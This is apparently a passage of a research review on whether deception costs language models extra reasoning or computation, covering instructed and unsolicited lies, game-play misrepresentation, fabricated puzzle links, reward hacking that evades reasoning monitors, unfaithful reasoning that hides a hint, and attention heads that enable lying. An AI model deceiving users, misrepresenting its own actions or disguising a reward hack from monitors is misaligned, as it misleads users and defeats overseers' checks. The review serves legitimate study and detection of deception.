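Conflicting information can lengthen a model's reasoning even when the model isn't lying. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports that models in thinking mode gave much longer responses when the prompt contained misleading information than when it contained helpful or irrelevant information. The paper suggests that the models may have been trying to reconcile conflicting cues. A control for the lying experiment could therefore include a misleading hint but ask for an honest answer.

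A more direct test would compare versions of the same model with and without honesty training. If the conflict between that training and the instruction to lie causes the longer reasoning, the difference in length between lying and truth-telling should shrink in the version without the training. This would help explain the longer reasoning, but it wouldn't settle whether the extra tokens count as a cost of deception, because a similar conflict may be part of what makes lying slow for people, as the first section explained.

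Williams and colleagues found that the difference in response time between lying and truth-telling was larger when people were told to lie than when they chose to. They had thought it likely that deciding to lie would take extra time, which would have produced the opposite pattern. If the same is true of models, experiments with instructed lies will overestimate the extra computation a model uses when it lies on its own initiative.

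In one of its liar texts, Gemma chooses D and then checks that D is false and that choosing it fits the role. This check adds tokens after the model has already chosen the false answer. The truth-teller example that Morales and colleagues set beside this text goes straight from the choice to the output.

The simplest control is to ask for the same check in every role. A researcher could also divide each text at the point where the model first settles on its final answer. A difference only in the second part would suggest that checking is responsible, while a difference in the first part would suggest that finding or choosing the lie is responsible.

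*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of reasoning in programming tasks, describes a procedure that could make this more precise. The researcher shortens a stored reasoning text and has the model answer again from what is left. This answer should be compared with a new answer based on the full text, because answering again can change the answer even when nothing has been removed. If Gemma usually gave the same lie without the last third of its reasoning, that third was unnecessary for the lie. The study found that models often write more reasoning than they need for their final solution.

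### Whether longer reasoning means harder work

The comparison with human response time depends on whether reasoning length increases with difficulty. The main evidence that it does is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), in which people and reasoning models were given the same problems. The number of tokens a model wrote predicted how long people took, both across problems of the same type and across different types of problem.

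According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the published study covers seven types of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. The most demanding for both were puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid changes into another and applies the change to a new grid. The researchers counted tokens because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

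Later studies disagree about how far to trust this relationship. People may take longer over a problem because it has more text to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) accounted for this when it tested how people and models choose between possible explanations, and still found a strongly significant correlation for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three models in the lying experiment. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), however, concluded that the supposed link between reasoning length and difficulty is misleading. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse proxy for computational cost and suggests that the number of layers a model uses for each token may be a better one.

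Even a reliable correlation would leave a gap in the argument, because De Varda and his colleagues varied the problems, whereas Morales and colleagues kept the problems the same and varied the instructions. A model might write more for a harder sum, which would also take a person longer, but it might also write more for an unusual role that a person would understand immediately. Giving people the same 210 questions and three roles would test this. If people answered quickly when told to ignore the truth, while the models wrote at length, token counts would be a poor guide to human effort when comparing the roles.

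*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* points out that similar token counts can also come from different kinds of work. GPT-OSS wrote about as much when lying as when playing the indifferent role, but it may have used the tokens to reject the truth when lying and to interpret its instructions when playing the indifferent role. Systematically classifying the content of the reasoning would reveal such a difference.

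### Response time and output length

Some companies hide a model's reasoning from users. OpenAI's API reports the number of reasoning tokens but not their content, which is one reason Morales and colleagues were interested in a measure that needs only the count. If even the count is unavailable, response time can sometimes replace it. The rank correlation between total response time and reasoning tokens was 0.972 for Gemma and above 0.999 for Qwen, both of which the researchers ran on their own computers. It was 0.783 for GPT-OSS, which they used through an online service.

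An outside observer may do much worse at estimating token counts from response time. Morales and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.37 between the two for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the earlier study *Time Will Tell*. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), however, found response time almost proportional to the number of tokens. The lower correlation is expected when network delays and other users' requests affect the timing.

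An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that lies take more tokens. At a 2024 hackathon on detecting deception, Siddharth and Rakesh Bakkireddy compared ordinary and deceptive responses from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, using 300 prompts and 1,200 responses. *Finding Deception in Language Models* (Kran and Vaidheeswaran, 2024) summarises the result as longer response times and "altered token usage" for deception. Morales and colleagues report that the deceptive responses had fewer tokens.

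The two experiments measured different things. GPT-3.5-turbo does not write separate reasoning before it answers, so its token count is the length of the answer the user sees. A deceptive answer may be short because it leaves out details, or because a flat denial takes fewer words than an explanation. Answers in the later experiment were always one letter, so their content could not affect the count this way.

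GPT-3.5-turbo's deceptive answers had fewer output tokens and so needed fewer forward passes, which means they took less computation in total, provided the prompts were of similar length. This is little evidence of how hard the lies were to produce. The slower responses are also difficult to interpret. If the deceptive answers were both shorter and slower, something other than token count must have affected the time, possibly the load from other users on the company's servers.

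### From group averages to single answers

Morales and colleagues compared the average length of reasoning across thousands of responses to the same questions under different instructions. They did not test a detector on individual answers, so the averages do not show whether anyone could identify a particular lie from the length of its reasoning. A person using a chatbot normally sees one response and has no truthful version to compare it with.

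Such a detector might work better for some models than for others. Qwen's token counts formed two peaks, with truthful responses mostly around the smaller count and responses from the other two roles around the larger. Gemma's averages differed by only about 10%, so variation between questions could easily hide the effect of the role. Even for Qwen, long reasoning could not distinguish a lie from an answer given without regard to truth, since the indifferent role produced the most tokens.

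Honest mistakes would also cause false alarms. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones in nearly all the models it examined, even though the models had not been told to lie. Difficult questions probably produce both long reasoning and mistakes. Difficulty cannot explain the difference in the lying experiment, where the models answered the same questions almost perfectly when told to be truthful, but it would be a serious problem for a detector used on ordinary conversations.

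The size of the effect may also differ in larger models. Gemma and Qwen are small, and both ran in compressed versions that store each parameter at low precision. GPT-OSS is larger but was also compressed, and it ran with the online service's default reasoning settings. All three are free to download, and the study included none of the leading commercial models. The ratio already varies from 1.1 to 3.1 across these three models, so the results give little basis for predicting it in another model.

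No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest related result that Morales and colleagues cite is in Taylor and Bergen's *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2026), which analysed four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and found longer reasoning when the models misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) studied instructed falsehoods, but it measured how uncertain models were about each token, using the probability of the chosen token and the entropy of the alternatives, rather than how many tokens they wrote. Some instructions to state falsehoods changed these measures, but the direction depended on the model. In the lying experiment, all three models changed in the same direction. A replication with several wordings and an equal number of true and false options would show whether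 that agreement comes from lying.

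## Reasoning length when deception is not requested

When Morales and colleagues told models to lie, the models wrote longer reasoning than when they played a truth-teller. The instruction to lie itself gave the models something to reason about, so unrequested lies should be a better test of whether deception lengthens reasoning. Studies of unrequested lies found opposite effects. Models wrote more before misleading an opponent in a game, but less before giving some false answers to a logic puzzle. The studies also define deception differently, and some of what they count as deception may be error.

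### Misleading messages in a game

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play two-player games with two options, A and B. In the main game, Matching Pennies, the model earns 20 points if both players choose the same letter, and its opponent earns 20 if the letters differ. The model chooses in secret and sends the opponent a message in its own words, and then the opponent chooses. A model that has chosen A can therefore gain by claiming to have chosen B, since an opponent who believes the message will pick A. Taylor and Bergen prompted the model to earn as many points as possible and did not mention lying.

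Taylor and Bergen counted a message as a misrepresentation if it named the option the model had not chosen. They ran 144 trials in each condition and compared Matching Pennies with games in which there was less to gain from lying. In one, every outcome was worth zero points, and in another, the opponent had already chosen, so the message could not affect the result. The same 11 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in either of these games, before correction for multiple tests. If the misrepresentations were random errors, their frequency would not depend on the incentive to lie.

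Four of the 18 were reasoning models: two sizes of GPT-OSS, Mistral's Magistral Small and a thinking version of Qwen3 30B. All four wrote significantly more words of reasoning in trials that ended in misrepresentation, which matches the direction of the result for instructed lies. Taylor and Bergen used a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the trials by length and checks whether those in one group tend to rank higher. The test doesn't measure the difference in words, and they plotted the word counts without reporting averages, so the size of the increase is unclear.

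### Why longer traces do not show that lying takes longer

Taylor and Bergen planned most of their comparisons before collecting data, but not this one. They sorted the trials by outcome afterwards, so the trials with lies may differ from the others in ways that also affect reasoning length.

The game itself is one such difference. All four reasoning models lied more in Matching Pennies, which gives a player more to think about, than in the game where every outcome was worth zero. Suppose a model writes 600 words of reasoning in every Matching Pennies trial and 200 in every zero-point trial, whether it lies or not. If it lies in 72 of 144 trials of the first game and 7 of 144 trials of the second, its reasoning averages 565 words before a lie and 338 before an honest message. A comparison that pooled the two games would find traces 67% longer before a lie, even though lying did not lengthen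 the traces in either game.

Comparing trials within one game would remove this problem but would not show whether deception leads to longer reasoning or the reverse. A model that happens to reason for longer may be more likely to notice that a misleading message is to its advantage. Another result in the study fits this explanation. In Matching Pennies, the thinking version of Qwen3 30B misrepresented its choices much more often than the ordinary version did, and Magistral did so more often than Mistral Small, its counterpart without reasoning training. This evidence is also correlational, as Taylor and Bergen acknowledge, because reasoning models and their counterparts have had different amounts of training.

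An honest message in Matching Pennies may also be strategic. The highest rate of misrepresentation was about 50%, which is what theory predicts for a player who expects a rational opponent and so must avoid being predictable. A model that reasons this way does the same strategic reasoning before a true message as before a false one. If this happened in many honest trials, the comparison would underestimate the difference between strategic lying and plain honesty.

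Taylor and Bergen suggest that honesty training may conflict with training to reason well, and that this lengthens the reasoning. They searched the reasoning traces for words such as "mislead" and "trick". After adjusting for length, they found mixed evidence that these words were more common before a misrepresentation, so the extra text was not consistently about deceiving the opponent.

Randomisation would normally settle such questions, but a researcher can randomly assign the incentive to lie and not the lie itself, because a lie told on instruction is no longer unsolicited. A partial solution would be to stop a reasoning trace before the model has chosen a message and generate many continuations from that point. The continuations would share the same game and earlier reasoning, so a difference in length between the deceptive and honest ones would be harder to attribute to anything other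 than the deception.

### Shorter reasoning before a false answer

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception in a setting with no obvious reward for it. They gave 16 models a list of facts about invented people, such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. The answer is yes in half of the basic question types, where the chain is complete, and no in the rest, where one link is missing. Chains have 3 to 80 people, and the facts appear in random order, so longer chains take more work to trace.

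After each question about a broken chain, the researchers asked a follow-up in the same conversation about a stretch half as long with the same missing link. They treated the answer to this easier question as a sign of what the model believed. They also asked reversed versions of the questions ("cannot contact") so that a bias toward yes or no would cancel out.

From the answers they calculated two scores. The deceptive intention score measures whether a model leans towards complete or broken chains:

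intention = ½ × log[(P₁ / P₂) × (P₃ / P₄)]

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of correct answers for complete and broken chains, and P₃ and P₄ are the same shares for the reversed wording. A model that is right about 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones, in both wordings, scores 0.41 with natural logarithms. A positive score means that the model tends to supply missing links, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication. A negative score means that it tends to overlook links that are there, which they call concealment.

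The deceptive behaviour score measures how often a model contradicts itself:

behaviour = √(Q₁ × Q₂)

where Q₁ is the share of cases in which the model gets the long question wrong and the follow-up right, and Q₂ is the same share for the reversed wording. For GPT-4.1 and chains of ten people, these were 41.5% and 17.4%, which gives a score of 0.269. Multiplying the shares can hide a contradiction that occurs in only one wording. OpenAI's o3-mini scored zero at this length because Q₁ was zero, although Q₂ was 10.4%.

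Both scores rose with the length of the chain in most models, and models that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models deceive, because guessing would not lean in one direction and a settled mistake would reappear in the follow-up, though they concede that neither score is conclusive alone. But a model that loses track of a long chain and falls back on "yes" would also lean in one direction and get the shorter question right. A shortcut like this could raise both scores without the model having worked out the truth, so many of these answers may be closer to indifference than to lying.

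The table gives the average length, in characters, of two Qwen3 models' reasoning about broken chains. "Inconsistent" refers to cases in which the model contradicted itself.

| People in chain | Wording | First question, all cases | First question, inconsistent | Follow-up, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal | 6,265 | 3,168 | 4,395 |
| 10 | Reversed | 6,040 | 5,450 | 11,380 |
| 20 | Normal | 18,445 | 13,288 | 17,170 |
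| 20 | Reversed | 15,879 | 13,756 | 15,382 |
| 40 | Normal | 29,337 | 6,484 | 24,865 |
| 40 | Reversed | 25,648 | 24,856 | 22,716 |
| 80 | Normal | 35,813 | 15,186 | 29,084 |
| 80 | Reversed | 31,872 | 25,798 | 29,709 |

In every row, the model wrote 3% to 78% less about the first question in the inconsistent cases than on average. It usually wrote more about the follow-up, even though the follow-up was half as long. Wu and colleagues state that this second pattern holds at every length, but the reversed wording with 40 people is an exception.

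They interpret the short traces as shortcuts. In one example, Qwen3-235B listed a link between Ryan James and Colin Hernandez among the given facts, although the prompt contained no such fact. It concluded after 3,130 characters that the chain was complete. For the follow-up, it wrote 19,033 characters, did not use the invented link and answered correctly. The model did not state an intention to deceive in the first trace. Inventing one link let it skip a long search, so the false answer took less reasoning than an honest attempt would have.

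Wu and colleagues add that the finding agrees with research showing that deception takes people more effort. The table seems to conflict with that claim, since the false answers came after less reasoning than usual.

Wu and colleagues' better evidence for extra effort comes from the smaller Qwen3-30B, which tended to overlook links in complete chains. With 20 people, its reasoning averaged 8,007 characters before a wrong answer and 4,565 before a right one. With 80 people, the averages were 20,758 and 16,785, and the wrong traces mentioned only 72% of the names, compared with 95% for the correct ones. One trace included a claim that every path had been checked, although it had not mentioned everyone. They infer that producing a plausible false account takes more effort than finding the correct solution. But complete chains had no follow-up question, so these are simply wrong answers, which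 tend to be longer even without deception, as discussed in the previous section. A model that lost track during a long search would produce the same pattern.

### Cheating with less reasoning than solving

Reward hacking is a clearer case of a shortcut. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring of a task to earn a high score without doing the task. Its reasoning may still look like a genuine solution and so mislead readers. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives the example of a maths problem whose ID number happens to contain the answer. The model uses the number but never mentions it in its reasoning.

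The study's detection method, TRACE, is based on the assumption that models cheat when cheating is easier than solving. It cuts the reasoning off at successive points, measures the reward the model can earn at each one, and calculates the area under the curve. If a model can earn the full reward only after writing 80% of its reasoning, the area is about 0.2. If it can after 10%, the area is about 0.9, and the remaining 90% of the text was unnecessary for the answer. In maths, TRACE detected hacking over 65% better than the strongest monitor that read the reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model. In coding, it did over 30% better than a 32-billion-parameter monitor.

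Cheating can therefore take little reasoning even when the model writes a lot. The rest of the text may help disguise the shortcut, or it may be a habit from training on worked solutions. Applying the same procedure to Taylor and Bergen's game traces could show whether the models needed the additional words to produce a misleading message.

### Reasoning that leaves out an influence

Researchers call a model's reasoning unfaithful when it leaves out or misstates what led to the answer. To test for this, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option B, and select the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. They then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

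In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and the unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning. Although unfaithful reasoning leaves out the hint, it may be longer because the model writes out a different justification for the same answer, whereas a model that mentions the hint can stop there.

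Two models are weak evidence for a general rule about length. When Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, the share of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method and model family than on size, so the difference in length may also vary between models. Classifying traces as faithful or unfaithful is also unreliable, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 traces gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Classification errors affect any comparison of length between the two groups.

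A difference in length could come from uncertainty rather than concealment, because a model that is unsure of an answer may write more and may also be more easily swayed by a hint. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers were more uncertain when they depended on parts of the reasoning that did not logically support them, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.88 across the models and datasets. The paper did not use the hint test to measure unfaithfulness, and a measure covering the whole trace showed no clear relation to uncertainty in the answer. Still, a comparison of lengths should match cases by how sure the model was before it saw the hint.

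Unfaithful reasoning may not be lying. A model may fail to mention a hint because its reasoning text contained no record of the hint's influence, just as people are often unaware of what swayed them. In such cases, longer text would not result from suppressing something the model could otherwise have reported.

### More reasoning, more honest choices

*Think Before You Lie* set the reasoning length and measured which option the model chose, whereas the studies described so far measured length after the model had chosen what to do. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee can either correct the mistake or accept the praise. Another sentence adds a penalty for honesty, such as losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000.

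In one condition, the researchers read the probabilities of the two options immediately after the dilemma, before the model wrote anything. In the others, they told the model to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length, and then asked for a decision. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families.

The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning raised that figure, and longer reasoning generally raised it further. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but the length of its reasoning made almost no difference. Some of the change came from the request to reason, which alone often turned a deceptive answer into an honest one before the model had written anything.

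This result is compatible with the claim that lies take more tokens. Suppose that, over 100 dilemmas, raising the limit from 4 sentences to 64 reduces the number of deceptive choices from 30 to 20. Those 20 could still follow longer reasoning than the 80 honest ones. The experiment tests how changing the length of reasoning affects honesty. To find out whether deceptive choices involve longer reasoning, researchers have to let the model end its reasoning without a set length and compare the lengths of honest and deceptive traces.

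Some data on that second question come from cases where reasoning changed the model's initial choice. In these cases, the researchers asked for an answer after every sentence of the reasoning. Deceptive final answers first appeared later than honest ones and took longer to settle. Reaching a deceptive choice may therefore take more reasoning, even though more reasoning makes such a choice less likely. But the models usually settled on an answer long before they stopped writing, so total length is a poor measure of how much reasoning either choice required.

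These results are harder to reconcile with Matching Pennies, where the reasoning models lied more than their counterparts. The tasks may explain the difference. The deceptive option is stated in each dilemma, so the model can choose it without any thought, while a player in Matching Pennies has to work out that a false message would help. The model is also asked for advice in the dilemmas, not for a lie. It can recommend accepting the praise without saying anything false itself, so the experiment does not measure the work of constructing a falsehood.

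### How easily deceptive choices change

The arguments in the reasoning explain honest choices much better than deceptive ones. To test whether reasoning helps because the model finds good arguments for honesty, the researchers gave another model Gemma's reasoning, cut off just before the decision, and asked it to predict the choice. The predictor was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to choose honesty but only about 53% of the time, roughly chance, when Gemma chose deception. With a cruder cut after 1,000 words, which sometimes left the decision in the text, accuracy on deceptive choices was between 70% and 81% across three models.

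The researchers propose a geometric explanation in which honest answers occupy a large, connected region in the space of the model's possible internal states, and deceptive answers occupy small islands. Each sentence of reasoning moves the model through this space, and it is more likely to leave an island than the large region.

They ran three tests to see which answers would change. They reworded the dilemmas, generated four more reasoning traces for each dilemma, and added random noise to a middle layer at every reasoning step, scaled to 2% of the norm of the last token's vector. In all three tests, deceptive answers turned honest much more often than the reverse.

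The first two tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because a rare answer changes more often than a common one for purely arithmetical reasons. If a model answers the same dilemma twice under the same conditions, an honest answer followed by a deceptive one is exactly as likely as the reverse. On average, therefore,

share of deceptive answers × how often they flip = share of honest answers × how often they flip

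When 80% of answers are honest, deceptive answers have to flip four times as often as honest ones, whatever the geometry. The same holds for rewording if the original wording is no different in kind from the others. To show that deceptive answers are unusually fragile, a study would have to find that they flip more than four times as often.

Noise can change the model's overall preferences, so the equation need not hold when noise is added. But the noise mattered only when it could accumulate over a whole reasoning trace. When the researchers added it once, immediately before an answer without reasoning, it had no significant effect on either kind of answer, except in Gemma 3 12B on one of the two datasets. The researchers suggest that a single disturbance is too small to push the model off an island. These results provide little evidence that deceptive choices are fragile within a single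 forward pass.

In a more direct test, the researchers took pairs of reasoning traces that had led to the same choice. They moved step by step from one trace's final-layer vector to the other's, checking at each step whether the model still gave that choice a probability above 50%.

| Model | Honest pairs that stayed above 50% | Deceptive pairs that stayed above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
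| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% |

The results for Gemma 3 12B and Olmo are consistent with deceptive regions being islands. The other two models showed a gap only with added noise, and it was modest. Reasoning made those models more honest too, so gaps between deceptive regions cannot fully explain the effect.

### The lie and the honest work it replaces

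Much of the disagreement about length disappears once one asks what the model would have had to do to be honest. Let h be the number of tokens needed to find the true answer, s the number needed to reject it and choose a falsehood, and g the number needed to make up an answer without finding the truth. Then

- a model that finds the truth and lies about it writes h + s tokens, which is always more than h
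- a model that makes up an answer writes g tokens, which is less than h whenever the honest work is long enough

In Matching Pennies, the model has already chosen its letter, so h is close to zero and lying saves almost no reasoning. Any reasoning about how to mislead the opponent adds to the total. In the contact puzzle, h grows with the number of people, while inventing one missing link takes about the same number of tokens however long the chain is. If tracing took 50 tokens per person and inventing a link took 500, the false answer would take more tokens than the true one in chains of fewer than ten people, and fewer in chains of more than ten.

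An experiment could test this with the contact puzzle by rewarding every answer that reports a complete chain, without asking for a lie. The share of names in the reasoning would roughly indicate whether the model had traced the chain. Where it had, the researcher would estimate s by comparing false answers with true ones at each length. Where it had not, the researcher would compare false claims to have checked the chain with open admissions that the answer is a guess. Both avoid the same search, so if the false claims take no more tokens than the admissions, the short traces that Wu and colleagues found are due to skipping the search and not to deceiving anyone about it.

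## What stops working when parts of the network are disabled

If a model lies in one word and writes no reasoning, it produces no extra tokens, so any extra computation has to happen inside the forward pass. Researchers look for it by changing something in the network and checking whether the model still lies. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, concluded from such experiments that models "steal compute" to lie, at positions that hold only formatting. Their results show which positions and parts of the network a lie depends on, but not that lying takes more computation than telling the truth.

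### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, the researcher sets the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream, and runs the rest of the network as usual. The researcher can also ablate something smaller, such as a single attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part. If a model told to lie about Australia's capital answers "Canberra" after an ablation, the lie depended on the missing output.

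Ablation removes a part's output to test whether the model can lie without it. Activation patching replaces the output instead, to test whether that part carries enough information to change the answer. The researcher runs the model on an honest prompt and on a lying prompt, copies the part's output from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes.

Neither method measures how much of the computation a part performs. A washing machine stops when its fuse is removed, even though the fuse does none of the washing. Ablation can also mislead because later layers may never receive a zero from that part in normal use, so the unfamiliar input itself may cause the failure. Some researchers therefore replace the part's output with its average instead of zero.

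### Candidate lies before the answer begins

Huan and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model whose arithmetic is worked out in the first section. They asked it factual questions with one-word answers, sometimes adding an instruction to lie or deceive the user.

Chat software puts a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer. In Llama these include a marker that ends the user's message and a header with the word "assistant". Huan and colleagues call them dummy tokens. They are the same in every conversation, but attention can still move information from the question and the instruction to their positions.

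To see what the model was computing there, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to an earlier layer's residual stream to get a provisional next-token prediction. For the lie about Australia, late layers confidently predicted "Canberra" at the question mark. Two positions later, the prediction was spread over "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At both positions, the last layer instead predicted the formatting token that comes next. At the final position, the model answered "Melbourne".

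The appendix reports that when the model answers truthfully, the true answer also appears in late layers before a formatting token replaces it in the last one. This pattern is therefore not a sign of lying, even though it resembles the psychologists' account of a liar retrieving the truth before replacing it. The predictions may be more spread out before a lie only because more answers are acceptable.

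### Disabling the dummy positions

The logit lens shows what a researcher can read from a vector, but not whether the model uses it, so Huan and colleagues zeroed the feed-forward outputs at the dummy positions, five neighbouring layers at a time, and averaged the results over 200 prompts. A language model scored each answer 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a weaker one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth.

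An average of 4.5 on this scale could mean half convincing lies and half truths, or half weak lies and half gibberish. The researchers checked separately and found that the model did switch to the truth when they disabled feed-forward blocks in roughly layers 1 to 15. Disabling the same blocks had little effect on truthful answers. The one visible dip, at layer 2, occurred because the model worded the truth differently and the automatic marking rejected it.

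They then blocked attention, to find out where the information came from.

| What they blocked | Layers where it disrupted lying most |
|---|---|
| Dummy positions reading the subject, such as "Australia" | About 10 |
| Dummy positions reading the words that ask for a lie | About 11 to 12 |
| All attention output at the final position | About 13 |

Huan and colleagues infer that the model uses the dummy positions as a scratchpad, where it collects and combines the subject and the instruction before passing the result to the final position, which produces the first word of the lie.

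The layer numbers are approximate. The first two tests used windows of five layers, so windows centred on layers 10 and 11 share four layers. This makes the order in which the model reads the subject and the instruction uncertain. The third test cut the final position off from the whole prompt, not only the dummy positions, so it shows when the final position reads something important but not which positions it reads from.

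The largest effect of the feed-forward ablations came at layer 2, well before the dummy positions seem to read the subject or the instruction, so it is also hard to attribute to computing the lie. A feed-forward block that early presumably has little to process except the formatting token itself. Disabling it may prevent the position from collecting information later.

Huan and colleagues repeated the interventions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found a similar structure somewhat later, at layers 13 to 23. Here they blocked only the connection from the dummy positions to the final position, and lying still fell, which is better evidence for the proposed route. The replication covered only lying prompts, so the evidence for a contrast with truthful answers comes from Llama.

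### Twelve attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. When the researchers disabled individual heads in layers 13 and 15, most had almost no effect on lying, but a few had a large effect.

They then searched for a small set of heads that lying depended on. They disabled the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head whose removal reduced it most with the first still disabled, and so on. Choosing 12 heads this way takes 12,222 comparisons, whereas testing every possible set of 12 would take more than 10²⁷. The search may miss the best set, but disabling the 12 heads it found reduced lying to the level of ordinary error. The test used questions that the model almost always answered correctly when asked plainly and falsely when told to lie.

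Disabling the heads also affected longer answers. When asked for an untruthful account of Jeff Bezos, the intact model described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads disabled it described him as the founder of Amazon.

The small number of heads that matter is weak evidence about how much computation lying takes. If these heads carry the instruction to lie from one position to another, disabling them has the same effect as deleting "Tell a lie" from the prompt. The model would tell the truth in both cases, even if the heads play no part in constructing the lie.

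Huan and colleagues also controlled lying without disabling any part of the network, by adding a vector to the residual stream in layers 10 to 15. At full strength, the vector raised the share of honest answers to lying prompts from 20% to 60%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was 61.3% without the vector and 59.4% to 59.7% with it. Pushing the model towards lying lowered accuracy to 57.1%. This larger drop may have occurred because a model pushed towards false answers also chooses wrong options on questions it could have answered correctly, so it isn't clear evidence that lying takes extra computation.

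### Whether a lie steals computation

The model performs about 16 billion operations at each of the four dummy positions that Huan and colleagues disabled, or about 64 billion in total, whether its answer is true or false. Lying changes only what the model computes at those positions and whether the answer depends on that computation.

A lie takes computation away from another task only if both need the same position at the same time. At a dummy position, the network only has to predict the next formatting token, which the chat software has already supplied. If a truthful answer leaves that position unused, a lie can use it without reducing the computation available for anything else.

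The dummy positions let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't give it more sequential steps. A lie could still need more of these positions than a truthful answer does. A researcher could test this by removing dummy tokens one at a time. If lies failed with one token left while truthful answers still worked, lying would need more positions. Because chat models learn to expect the full template, the test would also need an honest task of similar difficulty to measure how much the unfamiliar format alone hurts performance.

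### The missing control

Huan and colleagues conclude that models use the dummy positions as a scratchpad only when lying. But only the lying prompts contained an added instruction, so models may use the scratchpad for any instruction that changes the usual answer.

Using easy questions makes this problem worse. If an ablation makes a model stop following an instruction, the model is likely to give its normal answer, which for an easy question is the truth. An ablation that only weakened the model's ability to follow instructions would therefore change its lies to true answers without affecting its truthful ones, and would look as if it had disabled lying.

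A good control would be "Answer with the country's largest city. What is the capital of Australia?" The model has to replace "Canberra" with "Sydney", as it might when lying, but it does so because the user openly asked. Other instructions would separate the possible causes further.

| Added instruction | Expected answer | What it has in common with the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a fact | Canberra | An added instruction |
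| Answer in capital letters | CANBERRA | An instruction that changes the usual answer |
| Answer with the country's largest city | Sydney | An instruction that replaces the true answer |
| Answer with any Australian city except the capital | Sydney, Perth and others | Replacement, with several acceptable answers |

Suppose that disabling the dummy positions reduced successful lies from 95% to 20% and truthful answers from 98% to 96%. The drop for lies would be 73 percentage points larger. But if "largest city" answers also fell, from 95% to 25%, deception could account for only 5 of those points.

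### Studies with closer comparisons

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, with a system prompt that called for either honest or false answers. They then copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run, in layers 19 to 23 and at the last 25 token positions, which raised accuracy from 2% to 63%.

Campbell and colleagues then narrowed the patch to 46 heads in those five layers, 0.9% of all heads in the model. This worked better than patching all five layers, and the lying model gave correct answers on 83% of a set of scientific facts. Patching the same heads in the other direction made the honest model wrong about 80% of the time. The heads had less effect on other subjects, such as statements about inventions, where the patched lying model was right only 40% of the time, compared with 81% for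 the honest model.

The honest system prompt controls for the presence of an instruction, but not for an instruction to change the answer. One prompt that Campbell and colleagues class as lying nearly provides that control. It tells the model to output "True" if a statement is false and "False" if it is true, which reverses the labels without deceiving anyone. If the 46 heads matter as much under this prompt as under a request to deceive, they probably help the model reverse answers in general.

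Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Huan and colleagues studied. In *Representations in Motion*, they gave the model either an honest or a lying instruction and measured the direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. The directions under the two instructions were similar in early layers and nearly opposite in later ones. The same reversal appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. That task involves no deception, so the reversal is not specific to lying.

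Yang and colleagues also copied average head outputs from lying runs into honest ones, using 20 different lying prompts. Patching a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answer, while patching the same number of random heads produced almost none, so the effect depends on which heads are patched. Because the patching used only lying prompts, it doesn't show whether the same heads also handle the change of viewpoint.

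Heads involved in lying can also help keep a model from agreeing with false claims. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for heads that respond both to false statements and to a user's mistaken opinion. Zeroing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy in judging statements. Disabling heads made Llama more truthful in Huan's experiment but made Gemma less truthful in Pandey's. A plausible reason is that such heads carry a signal that a statement is false, which a model can use to lie or to correct a user.

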